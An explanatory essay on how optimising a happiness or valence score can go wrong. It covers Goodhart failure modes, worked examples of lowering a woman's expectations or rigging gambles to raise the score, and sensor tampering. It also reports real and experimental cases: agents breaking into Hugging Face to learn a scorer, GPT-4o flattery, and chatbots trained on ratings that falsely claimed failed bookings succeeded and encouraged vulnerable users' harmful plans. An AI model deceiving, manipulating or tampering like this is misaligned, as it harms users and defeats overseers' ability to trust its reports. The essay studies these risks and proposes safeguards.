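In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a less obvious case, in which good answers may tend to be long because informative answers take more words, but a system that learns to write longer answers doesn't make them more informative. Similarly, happy people may write cheerful messages, but teaching the woman to write cheerfully wouldn't make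 her happier.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. A company whose income depended on its users' valence scores could similarly ask for ratings only after good news. An AI system could also exploit the measure deliberately, but the 2022 experiments did not cover this, because their models weren't capable enough.

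### When more optimisation makes things worse

Suppose a score M equals the goal G plus an error ξ. Whether a strong optimiser does good or harm depends largely on how extreme the errors can get.

If both the goal and the error follow a bell curve, raising the score also raises the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that this holds even if the two are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is approximately

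m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, each further point on the score brings 0.8 points of the goal, however high the score goes.

The outcome can be much worse when the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, then among the highest-scoring options, those with higher scores tend to be worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a middle case, in which further optimisation achieves nothing.

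That earlier analysis assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and construct an example in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal. As the threshold m rises, the average value of the goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a thinner tail. With k = 3, a threshold ten times as high leaves a hundredth of the goal. A thinner tail therefore makes the goal fall faster in this example, the opposite of the pattern under independence. Predicting what optimising a valence estimate would do thus requires knowing both how often the estimate is badly wrong and whether it goes wrong when people are doing badly.

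A wristband's errors are ordinarily limited because nobody is trying to produce them. A system that can interfere with the wristband could produce an error of any size and might then neglect the person wearing it. The harmful case therefore seems more relevant for a powerful system, although nobody has measured the errors such a system would create.

Even a measure without random error can cause harm if it leaves out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several goods and a system whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one good eventually means less of another. In their example of a content feed, the objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. As the system optimizes this objective, the feed's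 total value rises at first and then falls.

Suppose a woman's welfare is the sum of the pleasure, friendship, knowledge and freedom in her life. As in the feed example, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. She starts with 3 units of pleasure and about 5.5 of each of the others, for a total of 19.5. A system that maximises her pleasure improves her life at first, raising the total to 20 when she has 5 units of each. It then keeps increasing her pleasure until she has 10 units of it and none of the other three, for a total of 10.

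Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an objective that leaves out some goods can cause a loss of any size if those goods can fall far enough and no gain in the other goods can make up for an unlimited fall. The theorem doesn't apply to a valence score that leaves out nothing of value, but a score can meet that condition only if hedonism is true and the formula for valence is correct.

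*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most general recent result. It concerns a very capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that acts at random is fairly harmless because it can't achieve much, but a competent one causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The designers have to specify a great many safe outcomes because they don't know which ones will be achievable.

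This theorem's main weakness is that it assumes the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about a similar one. In reality, if a woman enjoys dinner with a friend on Monday, she will probably enjoy it on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version for groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that this kind of generalisation wouldn't help enough. They leave more realistic kinds to future work. The theorem shows how a simple welfare formula could lead to disaster, but not how likely that is.

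### Raising happiness by lowering expectations

A system that maximises the happiness equation can raise the score by making people expect less. A gamble with expected value EV and outcome R adds

w_RPE·R − (w_RPE − w_EV)·EV

Lower expectations give a higher score whenever prediction errors have more weight than expected values, as they did in nearly all the gambling data. The table uses weights of 0.6 for errors and 0.4 for expected values.

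| What the woman gets | What she expects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 24 |
| 60 | 20 | 32 |
| 60 | 0 | 36 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 |

If she expects a roll worth 60 and gets it, the score is 24. If the system persuades her to expect one worth only 20 and then gives her a roll worth 50, the score is 26. The system therefore scores higher by deceiving her and giving her a worse roll.

The system can also raise the estimate by disguising a gift as a gamble. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) lists weights from the original gambling study of 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. Giving someone 2 units of reward openly adds 0.52 × 2 = 1.04. If the system instead offers her a gamble that supposedly pays 2 or nothing with equal odds, but rigs it so that she always wins, the expected value is 1 and the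 prediction error is +1, which adds 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.15.

The system could keep the woman's error at +2 even though she learns from experience. If she moves her expectation halfway towards each day's reward, the rolls would have to get better by 1 unit every day to maintain that error. But the system could instead keep the rolls the same and talk her expectation down by 1 every evening. This would take almost no effort as long as she believes what it tells her.

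The trick might also make her feel worse than the equation predicts. In the gambling games, players thought about a gamble for a few seconds before learning the outcome. Someone who hears every evening that tomorrow will be bad may spend the whole night dreading it. The equation was never fitted to dread that long, so its score could rise while she became less happy overall.

Daswani and Leike study the simpler theory that happiness is the temporal-difference error alone. They apply it to artificial agents and leave open whether such agents feel anything. In their example, a passenger on a plane gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The news makes her unhappy if she had expected a safe flight. But if she had expected a crash all along, the news changes little, and the theory counts her as happy because of the drink.

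They divide the part of the error that concerns the immediate reward into luck and pessimism:

reward − expected reward = (reward − true average) + (true average − expected reward)

The first bracket measures luck, which averages zero. The second measures pessimism, which is zero for an agent whose expectations are correct. The same division applies to news about future rewards, so an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good or bad that world is. A system that maximised this quantity for people could raise its score by keeping them ignorant and pessimistic, but not by improving the life of someone who already knew what to expect.

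An agent that never learns could have a positive prediction error at every step. Suppose rewards range from −10 to 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent always expects a total future reward of −110, its error at each step is r + 0.9 × (−110) + 110 = r + 11, which is at least +1 even when the reward is −10. Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent wouldn't act sensibly. In another example, they describe a pessimistic agent that never tries the action leading to better rewards and ends up with no happiness, while an optimistic agent suffers briefly and then does well. This is a good reason for an agent not to make itself pessimistic, but an outside system could deliver the rewards without the person having to look for them.

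### Setpoints, sweeteners and predictable lives

Under the homeostatic formula, lowering a setpoint can reduce drive as much as meeting the need. A woman with an energy level of 60 and a setpoint of 100 has a drive of 40. A drug that lowered her setpoint to 60 would reduce her drive to zero without feeding her. This could help someone who is well nourished but constantly hungry, but it would be disastrous for someone who is starving. A score based only on drive would improve by the same amount in both cases.

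The system could also raise its score with misleading tastes, because Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates a food's benefit from its taste and smell. Suppose a sweet drink without calories tastes as if it would reduce the woman's drive by 10. A proper meal scores 40, but only once, because it ends her hunger. The drink leaves her hungry and scores 10 every time, so five glasses score more than the meal. This works only while the taste continues to mislead her. If the designers scored the true reduction in drive instead, the system would get full credit for feeding her through a stomach tube.

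A system that minimised free energy would favour a life with few surprises. It could serve the woman the same meals at the same times, screen out strangers and discourage her from changing jobs. Built-in preferences, which active inference theorists use to answer the dark-room objection, would give the system a reason to keep her fed and warm. Information gain would give it a reason to let her explore, but in a small enough world she would soon have nothing left to learn.

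If the score depends on how fast free energy falls, a system could raise its score by confusing or frightening a user and then reassuring her. The rise and fall in free energy cancel over the whole episode, but the system still gains if the fright comes before scoring begins. For example, a chatbot scored only on its own conversations would benefit if a news app had just alarmed its users. Hesp and colleagues instead tie valence to people's confidence in their plans, which a system could raise by praising every plan and hiding evidence against it.

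### Tampering with the sensor or the brain

A capable system might find it easier to change the score directly than to make the woman happier. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. The system could replay yesterday's heart rate, put the wristband on someone calmer or edit the database. The woman would feel the same as before, but everyone who relied on the score would believe she was happier.

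Drugs or electrodes could instead change the brain signal that the sensor measures. If that signal is dopamine, evidence from addiction suggests that the woman could feel craving with little pleasure. If the system produced real pleasure, the score would be accurate, and she would be much like someone in Nozick's experience machine. Whether that would be good for her depends on whether hedonism is true, which we can't determine by measuring her brain.

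In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The incident makes adversarial Goodhart a practical concern, although the test had nothing to do with welfare and learning how a scorer works isn't the same as corrupting it. It also suggests that people who oversee a welfare-maximising system shouldn't rely on the system's own records.

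### Feeds and chatbots that optimise human reactions

The closest evidence on optimising feelings comes from systems that optimise other human reactions, such as clicks and thumbs-up ratings. Social media companies have for years ranked posts by how likely a user is to engage with them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's ranking on 806 users in February 2023. Each user rated the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

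| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.09 |
| Happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

This ranking increased every emotion the researchers asked about, and anger most of all. It would have counted as a success under a metric that measured only happiness.

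Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this reduced anger, sadness and anxiety and increased happiness. But users also saw fewer tweets from their political opponents, while the share of political tweets that were hostile to those opponents stayed about the same. Users may have felt better partly because they encountered less disagreement. The re-ranking had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from. The study also recorded reactions to single tweets, so it doesn't show how either ranking would affect someone over a year.

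Chatbots can respond to each person individually, which gives them more ways to please. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

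Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. Since the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but a system can also raise it by lowering people's expectations.

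A controlled experiment shows more clearly what training on approval can do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a chatbot that already had safety training on ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was behaving harmfully. When a booking tool failed, for example, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it learned to encourage those who would reward this.

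In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their personality and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average satisfaction score would not have revealed this, and neither would a separate score for each user, because the users it harmed gave it good ratings.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The main limitation is that other language models played the users and the researchers chose what those users would reward, so the experiment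 shows what a chatbot learns if some people respond this way but doesn't measure how many real people do.

### Safer uses of a valence estimate

Human reactions still contain useful information. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong. A valence estimate could therefore serve as an alarm. In a hospital, a high pain estimate could prompt a nurse to check on a patient who can't speak. If the system gets no reward for lower readings, it has no incentive to tamper with them. Researchers could also use the estimate, along with patients' own reports and later health, to compare two treatments.

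An alarm doesn't help people who feel good while being deceived, such as the users who welcomed the chatbot's encouragement. People can also create pressure to improve the number. If managers judge a ward by how often its alarms go off, staff may make the alarms less sensitive. Choosing between versions of a product by their scores is also a form of optimisation, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly on the basis of such scores.

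Another option is to limit how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues analyse a system that stays close to a safe starting point and chooses each option with a probability proportional to

usual frequency × e^(λ × score)

where λ is the pressure to raise the score. Applying this rule to the three outputs at the start of this section gives the following results.

| Pressure (λ) | Average quality |
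|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.55 |
| unlimited | 0.40 |

Moderate pressure makes the system choose A more often, while strong pressure makes it choose C. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even when designers can convey very little about what people want, some measure does better than nothing if the system optimises it gently enough. Finding the right amount of pressure is difficult because locating the peak in the table requires knowing the true quality.

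A fixed target, such as keeping someone's pain estimate below 3 out of 10, removes the incentive to push the score to extremes, so a system wouldn't sacrifice all of a person's friendships for a little more pleasure. But the system could still reach the target by tampering with the sensor. If it maximises the probability of staying within the target, it also has an incentive to control anything that might disturb the reading, including the person.

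Designers can also revise the objective while the system is in use. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular updates that account for what the system has neglected can keep a person better off, and so can limits on how much the system may change. This would prevent a gradual change like the one in which pleasure displaced everything else, but only if someone notices the neglect and can change the objective in time. OpenAI managed this within days because it could return users to an earlier version, but designers have no similar way to restore a person's expectations after they have changed over ten years.

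Using several models of valence makes some forms of manipulation easier to detect. If a system lowers the woman's expectation from 60 to 20, the happiness equation gives a higher score, while a theory that equates valence with expected value gives a lower one. A sudden divergence between the scores could trigger a human review. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures could make the result more robust, but leave this to future work.

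Models can agree and still be wrong, because they can share the same fault. Drive reduction, prediction error and falling free energy all gave the man with constant back pain a score of zero. Models that rely on the same wristband would also all be wrong if a system tampered with it. If designers reward the system for the average or the lowest of the models' scores, it can exploit that combined score too.

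*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for richer descriptions of what people value instead of a single number. It describes how a wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a count of daily users and finally quarterly revenue. A valence score might not distinguish friendship from compulsive scrolling, but a description that included why someone wants connection could help a system do so. The paper acknowledges that these richer models of value are still mostly theoretical.

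Consent addresses the separate problem of who decides what the system should pursue. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as a function to maximise and favour "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help with their long-term goals. For example, someone training for a marathon could ask a system to ignore her discomfort during runs, while another person might want it to treat any pain as a reason to stop.

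Informed consent would rule out many of the tricks described here, because they work only on people who don't know about them. The woman won't lower her expectations if the system tells her it is about to understate the quality of tomorrow's rolls. Consent wouldn't rule out a drug or an electrode that she knowingly accepts, or protect other people affected by her choice. The system may also influence her consent. After a year of lowered expectations, she might agree to a life she would have refused at the start. Asking her again after a month without the system would be a partial check, though she might refuse to stop using it for that long if she had come to depend on it.
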